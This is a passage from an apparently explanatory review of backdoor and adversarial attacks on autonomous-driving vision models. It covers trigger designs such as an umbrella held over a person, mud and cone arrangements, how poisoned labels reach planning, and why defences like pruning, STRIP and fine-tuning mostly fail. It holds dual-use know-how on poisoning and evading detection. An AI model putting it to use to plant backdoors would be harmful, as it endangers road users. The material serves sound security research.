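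The physical test was much more modest than the one with the cones. A small robot car drove at 1 km/h along a straight indoor track. The researchers put stickers with mud patterns on the track or dirtied up to a tenth of the camera lens. They counted the attack as successful if the car left its lane, and made 20 runs in each of three settings.

| Setting | No mud | Mud stickers on the track | Dirt on the lens |
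|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, normal indoor light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30° | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

Each run changes the result by five percentage points, so the differences between settings mean little. The difference between mud and no mud is far too large to be due to chance, but the study reports no runs in which a model without the backdoor drove past the same mud. Zhang, Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which dirty-looking patterns on the road misled lane detectors that had no backdoor, and dirt on the lens can hide the lane lines from any model. Some of the lane departures may therefore have nothing to do with the backdoor. At the scale of the toy car, the A4-sized stickers also correspond to a very large patch of mud on a real road.

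### A person under an umbrella

The highest success rates on real video come from a trigger defined by the position of one object relative to another. In *CIS-BA*, Zhao, Lang and colleagues (2025) used a person with an umbrella overhead. Their backdoored detectors either miss that person or label them as a stop sign.

The attacker in this study changes only labels and leaves the images unedited. COCO already contains many people with umbrellas, so Zhao and colleagues searched its labels for pairs of boxes in the right position and changed the labels there, which affected 1,779 of the 118,287 training images (1.5 per cent). They then trained two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv8, with standard settings.

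The researchers filmed nine videos with a phone, about 17,100 frames or nearly five minutes in total. In six, they varied the light from indoor lamps to strong sun, the distance from 1 to 17 metres, and the angle through a full turn of the person. The attack succeeded in 95.7 to 100 per cent of the frames in each of these videos. In the other three, the umbrella moved around and the researchers swapped the person or the umbrella, and the success rates were between 92 and 99 per cent.

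These results are far more consistent than those for the printed cat. A person with an umbrella is large, varies widely in the training data, and keeps roughly the same arrangement from every side. Poor light changes colours and textures but leaves the umbrella above the head. Zhao and colleagues also found that in YOLOv3 the backdoor appeared in an output that covers wide areas of the image, but not in one that covers areas too small to contain both the person and the umbrella. Context plays a similar role in segmentation backdoors such as IBA.

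The videos show only two people and two umbrellas, and all the frames come from nine recordings, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the attacks would work on a real street, where people and objects vary more. Zhao and colleagues also don't report how often a clean detector misses the same people. That matters for the disappearance attack, since any detector occasionally misses someone, but hardly for the other attack, since a clean detector would almost never mistake a pedestrian for a stop sign.

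### Backdoors that go off by accident

A trigger that works in any light and from any angle is useful to an attacker, but if it is a common object, it will also activate the backdoor when the attacker isn't there. People carry umbrellas whenever it rains, so a car with the umbrella backdoor would fail to detect pedestrians on every wet day.

Only Zhao and colleagues measured unintended activation as a rate of its own.

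| Study | Trigger | What the study reports about unintended activation |
|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Printed cartoon cat | Only the overall score on frames without the sheet |
| Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones | No such arrangement found in common traffic datasets |
| Zhang, Liu and colleagues | Mud on road or lens | 4 lane departures in 60 runs without mud |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Basketball | Only the overall score on ordinary images |
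| Zhao and colleagues | Person under an umbrella | 0 to 11% of frames in which the umbrella was out of position |
| Liu and colleagues | Mug | Only the overall score on ordinary images |

Zhao and colleagues tested frames that contained both a person and an umbrella, but not in the position that defines the trigger. On average, the backdoor activated in 0.5 to 3.9 per cent of these frames, depending on the detector and the attack. The highest rate was 10.99 per cent, for YOLOv8 in one video, which amounts to about 90 frames, or a second and a half. Most of the errors occurred when the umbrella was almost in the trigger position.

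This measures how precisely the model learned the attacker's definition of the trigger. It doesn't cover the more common accident, in which a stranger happens to hold an umbrella in exactly the right position. The backdoor then works as designed, and the measured success rates of over 90 per cent apply.

As with ConSeg's motorcycles, ordinary validation images must already contain the trigger. About 75 of COCO's 5,000 validation images would show it if it is as common there as in the training images. Yet the standard accuracy score fell by at most 0.9 points, because it averages over 80 classes and most of the people in the images have no umbrella. A developer who checked only the score would miss the fault, though looking through the pictures with umbrellas would reveal it within minutes. Labelling people as stop signs would reveal the backdoor at once, but failing to detect them would be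 less conspicuous, since a developer might conclude that umbrellas simply make people harder to detect.

Mud could be worse, because mud of almost any shape can activate the BadLANE backdoor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that ten mud patterns the model had never seen activated it about as well as the original ones. A camera on a winter road could collect such dirt within an hour. The four lane departures on the clean track might be false activations or ordinary driving errors, but there is no way to tell without runs by a clean model.

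The cones are at the other extreme, because Han and colleagues chose an arrangement that they couldn't find in existing datasets, so drivers should rarely encounter it by chance. But they didn't test similar scenes, such as two upright cones or a fallen one in a different place, which are common at roadworks. If the model had learned to respond to cones in general, it would fail at roadworks everywhere. BadLANE's results make this less likely, because the cone backdoor stopped working when only the cones' position changed.

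An attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that rarely appears by chance and one that works reliably. An attacker who can change only labels has less choice, because the trigger must already appear in the data often enough for the model to learn it. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the ASR levelled off only once at least 0.9 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, and anything that common in a dataset of street scenes will also be common on the street. An attacker who can also add images could pick a rare object and show it in many variations, as with the basketball and the mug. COCO labels cups and sports balls, so accidental activation would have been easy to test with these two triggers, but neither study reports how its backdoored detector behaved on those images.

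None of these studies reports the number of unintended activations per hour of ordinary driving, which would be the most useful figure for a driving system. The varied videos in BDD100K would make a good first test set. Running a backdoored model and a clean one on the same footage would separate unintended activations of the backdoor from the mistakes that any model makes.

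## Whether a wrong label becomes a wrong manoeuvre

When a vision model labels a car as road, the several other programs between its label map and the vehicle's brakes may correct the error or pass it on. Zhang and colleagues say that backdoors compromise a vehicle's planning as well as its perception, but they measured only the model's output in their experiments, as did Brosch and Maag.

*BADControl* (Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) divides driving software into three stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the scene. The prediction and planning stage estimates where other road users will go and chooses a path and speed. Control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking.

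### Where a vanished car could reappear

Suppose a vehicle is approaching a parked car and a trigger makes its segmentation model label the car as road. Nobody appears to have traced such an error through a complete driving system, but how the components work shows where the software could catch it.

The segmentation model's probabilities may still contain a little information about the correct label. If a pixel has only just flipped from car to road, they might be 0.48 for road and 0.47 for car. Downstream software can treat that pixel as doubtful only if it receives both numbers rather than just the winning label.

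The system is most likely to recover from a wrong label when it combines the camera's labels with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, or radar, which uses radio waves. A printed sticker that fools a camera model doesn't change the car's shape, so lidar still returns a cluster of points at car height where the label map shows road. The software will detect the car if it accepts an obstacle reported by one sensor, but will miss it if it requires camera and lidar to agree or uses the camera's labels to choose which lidar points to keep. Radar may help less with a parked car, because software that ignores stationary echoes to avoid braking for signs and bridges will ignore the car too.

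The same rules have the opposite effect when the model detects a car that isn't there. A system that acts on any single sensor will brake for it, while one that requires sensors to agree will ignore it, so no simple rule protects against both errors. Lidar is also less useful when the model labels a car as a person, because it confirms that something is there but may not identify it.

Lidar models can have backdoors too. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists three such attacks from 2022 and 2023, two on 3D object detection and one on lidar segmentation. The survey found no defence designed for any of them. To hide a car from both the camera and the lidar, an attacker would probably have to poison the data for both models and present both triggers at once, which is much harder than either attack alone. But combining sensors also creates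 weaknesses. In one experiment the survey cites, delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut a combined detector's accuracy by 88.5 per cent.

The next chance to correct the error is tracking, which links the objects found in one frame to those in the next. Trackers usually keep an object for a short time after the model stops detecting it, because even good models miss things occasionally. A tracker can therefore bridge a gap of a few frames if the vehicle recognised the parked car from far away and the trigger took effect only later, as is likely with a printed sign too small to work at a distance. It can't help if the gap is longer than its limit, or if the model missed the car from the start.

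If a missed car is still missing after tracking, later stages are unlikely to recover it. Prediction works from the list of known objects, so it makes no forecast for a car that isn't on it. The planner then treats the road as free and doesn't slow down for the car. The controller follows the plan, and even a controller that keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead depends on perception to supply that distance. A separate emergency brake with its own sensor can still override the plan if it doesn't rely on the same label map.

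The timing of the error matters as much as its length. A vehicle at speed $v$ that reacts after a delay $t$ and brakes with deceleration $a$ stops within

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h, the vehicle needs 19 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and hard braking at 8 m/s². If the parked car disappears from the model's output for two seconds when it is 60 metres away, the vehicle travels 28 metres before the car reappears and can still stop in the remaining 32. If the same gap begins at 40 metres, only 12 metres remain, and the vehicle hits the car at about 37 km/h.

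The later stages can also contain backdoors, which can cause a wrong manoeuvre even when the label map is correct. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) planted one in a model that predicts the paths of other vehicles. Burbano and colleagues planted one in the controller by poisoning the driving records that engineers use to tune it. When a car ahead sped up and slowed down in a particular pattern, the victim's cruise control crashed in every test, but it never crashed without the backdoor. In a lane-keeping test, 62 per cent of the vehicle ended up in the opposing lane.

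### Camera-only and end-to-end systems

A camera-only vehicle lacks the independent distance measurement that makes recovery most likely, but it still has some checks. A second camera might see the car but not the trigger, and a stereo pair can measure distance by comparing two views, without using class labels. These checks are weaker than lidar because bad light or dirty lenses can affect all the cameras at once.

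An end-to-end system replaces most of the chain with one network that turns sensor data into a path or driving commands. It may not produce a label map or object list for another program to check. If it does produce a label map, the planning part may not use it, so we couldn't use a high ASR on the labels to predict what the vehicle will do.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) show how much the remaining parts of a driving system can matter. In the CARLA simulator, they tested three camera-only driving agents, complete programs that turn sensor data into driving commands. The tests were closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions changed what its camera recorded next. The attacks used printed adversarial examples, not backdoors.

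Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. Patterns designed to steer it off course misled the networks of two agents, NEAT and TCP, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both agents have a rule that overrides the network when the network's path points too far from the next GPS target. With this rule switched off, the pattern steered TCP out of its lane. NEAT still stayed on course, which Wong and colleagues attribute to its controller. They estimate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

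That protection wouldn't help with a vanished car, because the vehicle could hit it by continuing along its planned route at its current speed, which a GPS rule would allow. The stopping attacks more closely resemble invented obstacles, and they suggest that the rest of an agent does little to prevent needless braking. However, the tests covered only two places in one simulated town, and Wong and colleagues made the attack easier by turning off the simulator's lighting effects on the patterns.

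*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), which studied vehicles that share sensor data, offers the nearest parallel to a vanished car. An attacker falsified the shared data so that a stopped car slightly blocking the lane appeared to stand outside it. In closed-loop CARLA tests, this delayed braking in four of ten cases. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5, and in the worst case the vehicle was still moving at 22 km/h with 0.1 seconds left. The attack also caused needless braking on 9 of 12 roads. Perception errors can therefore affect braking, but shifting the obstacle out of the lane did not delay it in most cases.

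### A backdoor in the forecast

In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) traced a backdoor from perception to the planned path. They attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from recent ones. A second network plans the vehicle's path from the world model's internal representation of the future.

The researchers poisoned clips from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They added an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet to the model's four input frames and left the four frames it has to predict unchanged. The model learned that when this rider appears, the road ahead will soon be clear. The planning network trained only on correct paths. This attack needs no false labels, although anyone who watched a poisoned clip would see the rider disappear between two frames.

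The table shows the results when the rider was visible in all four input frames. A plan counts as unsafe if the vehicle continues forward when it should yield.

| World model's training data | Rider missing from forecast | Unsafe plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% poisoned | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% poisoned | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model's results suggest that the planner relies on the forecast. Its plans were unsafe in about two thirds of the cases where the rider was missing from the forecast, but in only 6 per cent of the others. This isn't proof, because difficult scenes could cause both errors, but the rise in unsafe plans from 12.5 to 86.2 per cent is strong evidence that the backdoor affects planning as well as the predicted images.

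The backdoor was less selective than an attacker would want. A rider in blue caused both errors in 24.6 per cent of cases, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4 per cent. Shuai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model responds mainly to the intended rider, but a vehicle that ignored a quarter of other delivery riders would soon attract attention.

The exact percentages are less certain than they look because the size of the test set is unclear. The appendix lists only 28 validation windows for the 5 per cent attack, but 92.5 per cent isn't a possible result with 28 windows. The definition of an unsafe plan is also crude. It requires the path to end at least 1.0 ahead of the vehicle, with no unit given. If the unit is metres, even an emergency stop from 50 km/h would count as unsafe.

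Shuai and colleagues ran an open-loop test, in which the planner proposed a path for recorded footage but no vehicle drove along it, and they didn't measure collisions. In a moving car, the system would plan again several times a second as the rider came closer. The backdoor might erase the rider each time, or it might fail once while there was still enough room to brake. The system used only a front camera, so it had no lidar data that could have corrected the error.

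### Hijacking a car with a screen

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that hijacks a vehicle without breaking into its computer. The attacker drives ahead of the victim with a screen on the back of the car, which shows adversarial patterns that make the victim's driving model steer left, steer right or go straight. A rear-facing camera films the victim's response, and the system changes the pattern when the victim drifts from the attacker's route. The attack is not a backdoor because it involves no poisoned data.

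The researchers tested 39 false routes in CARLA with each of two driving agents, SimLingo and TCP. With each agent, the victim reached the attacker's destination on 34 routes, or 87 per cent. Individual patterns were less reliable. After a change of pattern, the victim's steering moved in the intended direction 73.3 per cent of the time for SimLingo and 78.8 per cent for TCP. The attack could still succeed because the attacker saw the errors and corrected them, which a test on single images would not have shown.

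The result for TCP is surprising because Wong and colleagues had found that its GPS rule blocked steering attacks. Wong's team used a fixed pattern, whereas Sun and colleagues could adjust theirs continually, and the two teams also used different CARLA versions and routes. It isn't clear which difference matters. If the GPS rule was active in both tests, it offers less protection than the earlier results suggested.

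Sun and colleagues also built a physical version indoors, using small model cars and a phone as the screen. They showed that visual manipulation can control a complete driving agent over a whole route, at least in simulation, but not that an attacker could gain the same control by poisoning training data.

### What VillainNet tested

Georgia Tech's January 2026 announcement, *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles*, described a backdoor called VillainNet. According to the announcement, the backdoor is almost certain to succeed once triggered and gives attackers control of the vehicle. In one scenario, hackers wait for rain, take over a self-driving taxi and hold its passengers hostage.

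The experiments behind this were much narrower. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) studied supernets, large networks that contain many smaller ones. A system can switch between these subnetworks while running, for example to a slower but more accurate one in bad weather. Their attack mostly confines a backdoor to a chosen subnetwork, so tests of the others are likely to miss it.

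The researchers tested the image classifiers OFAMobileNetV3 and OFAResNet on CIFAR-10, a general collection of small pictures, and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The trigger was a coloured square. On the traffic signs, the attack success rate ranged from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent, depending on the subnetwork. The researchers didn't test the attack in a vehicle or a driving simulator, and the storm appears only as an illustration. A classifier that misreads a sign is a hazard, but it doesn't give anyone control of the car. The attacker must also change the training procedure, so supplying poisoned images wouldn't be enough.

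Georgia Tech also calls detection infeasible because it would take 66 times as much computing power. That figure is the average number of subnetworks a defender would have to test, but testing 66 small classifiers is feasible. A bigger problem is that the calculation relies on the attack success rate for images with the trigger, and a real defender wouldn't know that rate.

### What a closed-loop test would need to record

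No closed-loop test of a backdoored segmentation model appears to have been published by December 2026, but other backdoored models have been tested in simulation. *Bait and Switch* (2020) used CARLA to study a backdoor in a traffic-light classifier, with pictures on billboards as triggers. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) studied end-to-end driving agents, with the movements of nearby vehicles as the trigger. Neither paper shows how a vehicle would drive if a segmentation model left a car out of its label map.

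Such a test would need to compare driving with and without the attack, because driving agents often fail even when nothing is attacking them. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024), which used the driving models UniAD and VAD, shows an attacked agent in CARLA hitting a bicycle that it otherwise avoids. But *nuCarla* (2025) reports that versions of these two models succeeded on only 16.36 and 15.00 per cent of 220 short routes without any attack. When an agent fails that often, a collision near a trigger is weak evidence that the trigger caused it.

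Researchers would therefore have to run a clean and a backdoored model on the same routes, each with and without the trigger. If $C$ is the share of runs that end in a collision, the effect of the backdoor is

$$\Delta = (C_{\text{backdoored, trigger}} - C_{\text{backdoored, none}}) - (C_{\text{clean, trigger}} - C_{\text{clean, none}})$$

The second bracket removes collisions that the trigger would cause even without a backdoor, for instance by disrupting a clean model's predictions. Each condition would need many runs, because even 30 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of about 10 per cent.

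The usual CARLA driving score wouldn't be enough, because a car that stops for an obstacle that isn't there could score about the same as one that hits a real obstacle. *AD²* (2026) explains that the score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The test should record collisions and needless stops separately, along with the impact speed and the time to collision when braking begins.

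It should also save the output of every stage: the label map, the combined obstacle list, the tracks, the planned path and the brake command. If the car vanishes from the label map but the vehicle still stops safely, these records would show which stage corrected the error. Repeating the runs without lidar would show how much protection lidar provides.

A model trained on Cityscapes may label simulated streets poorly. Researchers could train on poisoned images from the simulator instead, but they would first have to check that the clean model labels those streets well and that the backdoor works on them. Otherwise the car might drive safely only because the trigger had failed.

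## Trials of defences on poisoned segmentation models

A defence against backdoors can act during training, on the trained model, on each camera image, or on the label map the model produces. Most of the defences that researchers have tried on street scenes come from image classification, where each image has a single label, and they have mostly performed poorly.

Zhang and colleagues tested six such methods on BDD100K with the ConvNeXt-T model. Brosch and Maag tested four on Cityscapes while evaluating their own defence, RePAIR. Both teams tried to remove BADSEG's car-to-road backdoor, and the table shows the attack success rate (ASR) that remained.

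| Defence | ConvNeXt-T, BDD100K | DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | SegFormer, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.28% | 95.49% | 87.39% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 77.50% | 17.29% | 62.48% |
| Fine-tuning on 10% clean data | 52.93% | 13.42% | 86.46% |
| Pruning 10% of channels | 93.41% | 96.63% | 87.53% |
| Segment Cleanse | not tested | 3.31% | 80.67% |

Pruning fails on every model tested. The other methods work on one model but not another, and two of the low figures for DeepLabV3+ came with a large drop in the model's ordinary performance.

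### Unlearning during training

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), or ABL, relies on the speed at which a network learns different examples. A trigger is a simple clue that always points to the same answer, so the loss on poisoned examples usually drops early. ABL first exaggerates this difference. Whenever the loss on an example falls below a threshold, training pushes it back up, so examples that keep sinking stand out. The method then sets aside a small group $B$ with the lowest losses and trains on the whole dataset $D$ with the sign reversed for that group:

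$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus B} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \;-\; \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)$$

The minus sign makes the model worse at the examples in $B$, so it unlearns the link between trigger and target. $B$ can be small. Brosch and Maag set aside 1 per cent of the training images, about 30 in Cityscapes, although about 298 were poisoned. But most of the images in $B$ have to be poisoned, or the model unlearns how to segment ordinary street scenes.

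Poisoned images are much harder to find in segmentation, because the loss on an image is an average over all its pixels. Suppose cars cover 7 per cent of a poisoned image. The model has already learned the false labels on those pixels, where its loss is 0.05, but its loss on the other pixels is still 0.30. The average is 0.28, which would hardly stand out, since a clean image of an empty road under a clear sky could easily have a lower loss. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the losses of clean and poisoned images, the two groups overlapped heavily.

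ABL did little on BDD100K. The largest drop in ASR was for OFBA, from 79 to 55 per cent. The ASR fell from 83 to 72 per cent for IBA and stayed at about 90 per cent for BADSEG's road-to-car and sidewalk-to-road attacks. HBA's ASR was 18.15 per cent without any defence and 15.89 per cent with ABL, although Zhang and colleagues say that ABL can mitigate simpler attacks such as HBA.

The results on Cityscapes are much more erratic. With DeepLabV3+, ABL removed ConSeg and OFBA almost completely but left the ASR of both versions of IBA above 80 per cent. Brosch and Maag report that it also reduced the average mIoU on ordinary images from 73.28 to 40.97 per cent on DeepLabV3+ and from 75.80 to 22.50 per cent on SegFormer. When mIoU is this low, a low ASR means little, because a model that labels cars as buildings has a car-to-road ASR of zero but still fails to identify the cars.

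The damage was much milder on BDD100K, where the model with the car-to-road backdoor fell from 63.10 to 58.83 per cent. Brosch and Maag list zero "recovery epochs" in their settings for ABL, so they presumably skipped a stage of ordinary training that could have repaired some of the damage. If so, their trial is a poor guide to how much damage the full ABL procedure does.

### Fine-tuning on clean images

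A developer can try to remove a backdoor from a finished model by continuing to train it on images known to be clean. The weakness of this approach is that clean images contain no trigger, so they do not contradict the learned rule that labels cars near the trigger as road. Training removes the rule only as a side effect of changing the model's parameters for other reasons.

Fine-tuning weakens the backdoor much more when more clean data is used. On BDD100K, ten passes through a clean subset cut the car-to-road ASR from 94 per cent to 91 per cent when the subset was 1 per cent of the training set, to 62 per cent when it was 5 per cent, and to 53 per cent when it was 10 per cent. The other BADSEG attacks ended between 49 and 58 per cent. Zhang and colleagues don't report the mIoU afterwards, so it is unknown whether fine-tuning made segmentation less accurate. They stress that their attacks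 resist fine-tuning better than older ones such as IBA, which fell to 39 per cent. But part of that gap existed before fine-tuning, because IBA started with a lower ASR. It lost a little over half of its original ASR, while the car-to-road attack lost a little under half.

Three teams have fine-tuned models with IBA backdoors on 10 per cent clean data, and their results vary widely.

| Study | Model | Version of IBA | ASR before | ASR after |
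|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | DeepLabV3 | Baseline | 93.04% | 7.70% |
| Lan and colleagues | DeepLabV3 | NNI | 95.46% | 55.08% |
| Lan and colleagues | DeepLabV3 | PRL | 96.75% | 29.48% |
| Brosch and Maag | DeepLabV3+ | NNI | 88.56% | 56.36% |
| Brosch and Maag | DeepLabV3+ | PRL | 97.41% | 12.35% |
| Brosch and Maag | SegFormer | NNI | 26.43% | 26.57% |
| Brosch and Maag | SegFormer | PRL | 28.71% | 35.44% |
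| Zhang and colleagues | ConvNeXt-T | not stated | 83.14% | 38.67% |

Both teams that tested NNI on a DeepLab model found that it survives much better than PRL and ends at about 55 per cent. Nobody has explained why a backdoor learned from nearby triggers is harder to remove.

The contrast between DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer is easier to explain. Fine-tuning changed the DeepLabV3+ models drastically, cutting their average mIoU on ordinary images from 73.28 to 37.65 per cent, whereas the SegFormer models lost less than three points and kept their backdoors. In these trials, fine-tuning removed backdoors only where it also made the model much worse at segmentation. A gentler or longer schedule might do better on DeepLabV3+, but Brosch and Maag tried only one schedule.

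ConSeg survived even the drastic version, with an ASR of 85 per cent on DeepLabV3+. Abbasi and colleagues similarly measured an ASR above 80 per cent after fine-tuning on 20 per cent clean data. The trigger may be the reason, since training on ordinary street scenes still uses the features that recognise motorcycles but not those that detect a cartoon cat.

Clean data also takes a lot of work to produce. Ten per cent of Cityscapes is 298 images, which would take about 450 hours to annotate at the original annotators' rate of an hour and a half per image. A developer can't take these images from the suspect dataset, because a random tenth of it would be poisoned too.

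### Pruning and Segment Cleanse

Pruning is meant to remove neurons that detect the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues found in their sign detector. If such neurons stay inactive on clean images, a defender can disable them by running clean images through the network, ranking its channels (the separate feature maps within a layer) by activity, and switching off the least active.

Pruning channels hardly affects the backdoor in segmentation models. Zhang and colleagues switched off up to 10 per cent of the channels in the final layer, and the ASR never changed by more than about 1.5 points. They suggest that the trigger's features are spread over many channels and positions. Lan and colleagues pruned slightly more, removing 30 of 256 channels from the last convolutional layer of DeepLabV3. The ASR stayed between 84 and 94 per cent, but the mIoU on ordinary images fell from about 73 per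 cent to between 58 and 61, so the model had needed channels that looked dispensable. In the trials by Brosch and Maag, pruning a tenth of the channels lowered the mIoU by only about a point, and some attacks became slightly stronger.

Segment Cleanse, which Mao and colleagues proposed together with OFBA, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible target class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign objects to that class. In a clean model this should take a large change to the image, but in a backdoored model a small change is enough. If the search finds such a pattern, the defender retrains the model to ignore it.

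On DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse worked very well against some attacks. It cut the ASR of both versions of IBA and OFBA to below 1 per cent without reducing average mIoU. But ConSeg's ASR was 86.23 per cent both before and after, which suggests that the search found no trigger and the method left the model unchanged. Segment Cleanse searches for a compact pattern, so it is unlikely to find ConSeg's trigger, a motorcycle. The type of trigger can't be the only difficulty, because BADSEG's car-to-person attack uses a simple geometric shape and still had an ASR of 94 per cent afterwards. On SegFormer, Segment Cleanse lowered no attack's ASR by more than 14 points.

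Brosch and Maag gave the method 1,000 clean images, about a third as many as the Cityscapes training set contains. A developer with that many trusted images might prefer to check the suspect ones by hand.

### Checking each incoming image

Other methods leave the model unchanged and try to detect images that contain a trigger. Zhang and colleagues adapted three of these methods to segmentation.

STRIP overlays an incoming image with other pictures and watches how much the prediction changes. A classifier with a backdoor keeps giving the attacker's label whatever the overlay, because the trigger outweighs everything else. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

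$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when the model is certain and about 2.9 when it spreads its probability evenly over 19 classes. Unusually low entropy suggests a trigger. For segmentation, Zhang and colleagues computed the entropy at each pixel and combined the values into one score per image.

TeCo instead corrupts the image in 15 ways, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and records how severe each corruption has to be before the prediction breaks down. A clean image should withstand different corruptions about equally well, while a trigger may survive fog but be destroyed by blur. The adapted version counts a prediction as broken when the new label map differs too much from the original.

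Beatrix measures how strongly pairs of features inside the network occur together, then compares the result with other images of the same class. A street scene has no single class, so Zhang and colleagues first used the class that covered the largest area, typically road, and then repeated the test using car.

The table shows each detector's area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that the detector rates a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The TeCo column uses the most sensitive of three thresholds.

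| Attack | STRIP | TeCo | Beatrix, largest class | Beatrix, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA | 0.459 | 0.577 | 0.515 | 0.530 |
| Car to person | 0.426 | 0.502 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| Car to road | 0.502 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Road to car | 0.517 | 0.483 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Sidewalk to road | 0.488 | 0.489 | 0.510 | 0.655 |

These methods lose their signal for much the same reason as ABL. A classifier gives each image a single label, which the trigger determines, but in a street scene the trigger determines only the labels of the cars. The labels of the sky, buildings and trees respond to overlays and corruption as they would in any other image, so the cars barely affect the score of a detector that combines all the pixels. The best result for Beatrix fits this explanation, since sidewalks cover more of the scene than most objects do, and Zhang and colleagues make the same point.

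Even the better-scoring defences in the table are unusable in a vehicle. TeCo caught 38 per cent of the images with the car-to-road trigger but, judging by its scores, also flagged about 16 per cent of the clean ones. At ten frames per second, that is more than one false alarm a second. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists delay and false alarms as general drawbacks of checking inputs at run time.

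Studies disagree on whether STRIP can detect IBA. In *ConSeg*, Abbasi and colleagues found that IBA images have clearly different entropy from clean ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues got an AUC of 0.459 for IBA. The *ConSeg* experiments used much smaller images, and the paper doesn't explain how it combined pixel entropies into an image score. Either could explain the disagreement. Each team found that STRIP and TeCo fail against its own attacks. With a threshold that rejected 2 per cent of clean Cityscapes images, STRIP let through 99.99 per cent of images containing ConSeg's motorcycle.

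Abbasi and colleagues also tried a detector that splits an image into coarse and fine patterns and looks for an excess of fine detail. Its average AUC was 0.97 for IBA's pasted cat, but only 0.55 for ConSeg and 0.47 for HBA with a natural trigger. The HBA result is unsurprising because the original form of that attack falsifies only the labels, so the detector would be comparing ordinary photographs with other ordinary photographs. The IBA result might not hold on real streets, because the detector may be responding to traces of digital editing, which a printed cat filmed by a camera wouldn't have.

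A perfect detector would still leave the vehicle with a problem, because an alarm doesn't put the missing car back on the label map.

### How RePAIR finds and reverses the shift

Brosch and Maag designed RePAIR to correct the label map pixel by pixel, without retraining the model. It needs no labelled images and no knowledge of the trigger, the victim class or the target class.

The method depends on a backdoor often changing a model's final decision more than its intermediate features. In DeepLabV3+, the useful features are at the end of the backbone, just before the wide filters. There, a pixel on a triggered car often still resembles other car pixels, even though the final layers label it as road. This makes sense for IBA, because the wide filters connect a distant picture to the car. But RePAIR also works when the trigger is on the car itself, so the wide filters can't be the whole explanation.

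To detect the contradiction, RePAIR first works out what each class normally looks like inside the network. It averages the feature vectors $z(x)$ over the set $P_k$ of pixels that the model labels as class $k$, and then assigns every pixel an internal label, the class whose average is most similar:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{x\in P_k} z(x), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{int}}(x) = \arg\max_k \cos\big(z(x),\mu_k\big)$$

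It does this on a pool of unlabelled images, some of which may contain the trigger, and leaves each image out of the average used to assess it. Then, for each ordered pair of classes (342 pairs for 19 classes), it measures how often the internal label is the first class while the model's output is the second. A backdoor concentrates these mismatches in one pair, such as an internal label of car and an output of road. If no pair stands out clearly enough, RePAIR stays off.

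Next, the method selects reference images to model normal behaviour. It permanently discards images in which the internal evidence for the victim class has dropped sharply. At least 24 images covering three quarters of the classes must remain, or the method again stays off. Brosch and Maag call these images "safety-approved" rather than clean, because nobody has confirmed that they are free of triggers.

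In each new image, RePAIR selects the pixels that the model labels as road but whose features match a car. Using further tests, it also selects pixels with weaker evidence, such as those where the probability of road exceeds that of car by more than it does at comparable reference pixels. For each selected pixel, the method finds similar car pixels in the reference images, moves the pixel's features towards theirs, and reruns the rest of the network. The search for similar pixels ignores the feature direction that separates cars from roads, because the attack has distorted it.

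The idea behind this is the probability shift that Brosch and Maag use to describe a backdoor, $q = p + \xi(e_t - e_v)$, where an amount $\xi$ moves from the victim class to the target class. Its inverse moves the same amount back:

$$p = q + \xi\,(e_v - e_t)$$

A pixel might have probabilities of 0.80 for car, 0.15 for road and 0.05 for everything else. If the trigger moves 0.60 from car to road, the pixel has 0.20 for car and 0.75 for road, and moving 0.60 back restores the original values. RePAIR can't do this calculation because it has no access to $p$ or $\xi$, so it has to estimate from the reference images what a car pixel should look like.

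If the pixel still comes out as road after the change to its features, RePAIR adjusts the model's raw scores $\ell$, the numbers that the network converts into probabilities. Let $m$ be the lead over road that car pixels normally have in the reference images. The full correction is

$$d = \max\big(0,\; m - (\ell_v - \ell_t)\big), \qquad \ell_v \to \ell_v + \tfrac{d}{2}, \qquad \ell_t \to \ell_t - \tfrac{d}{2}$$

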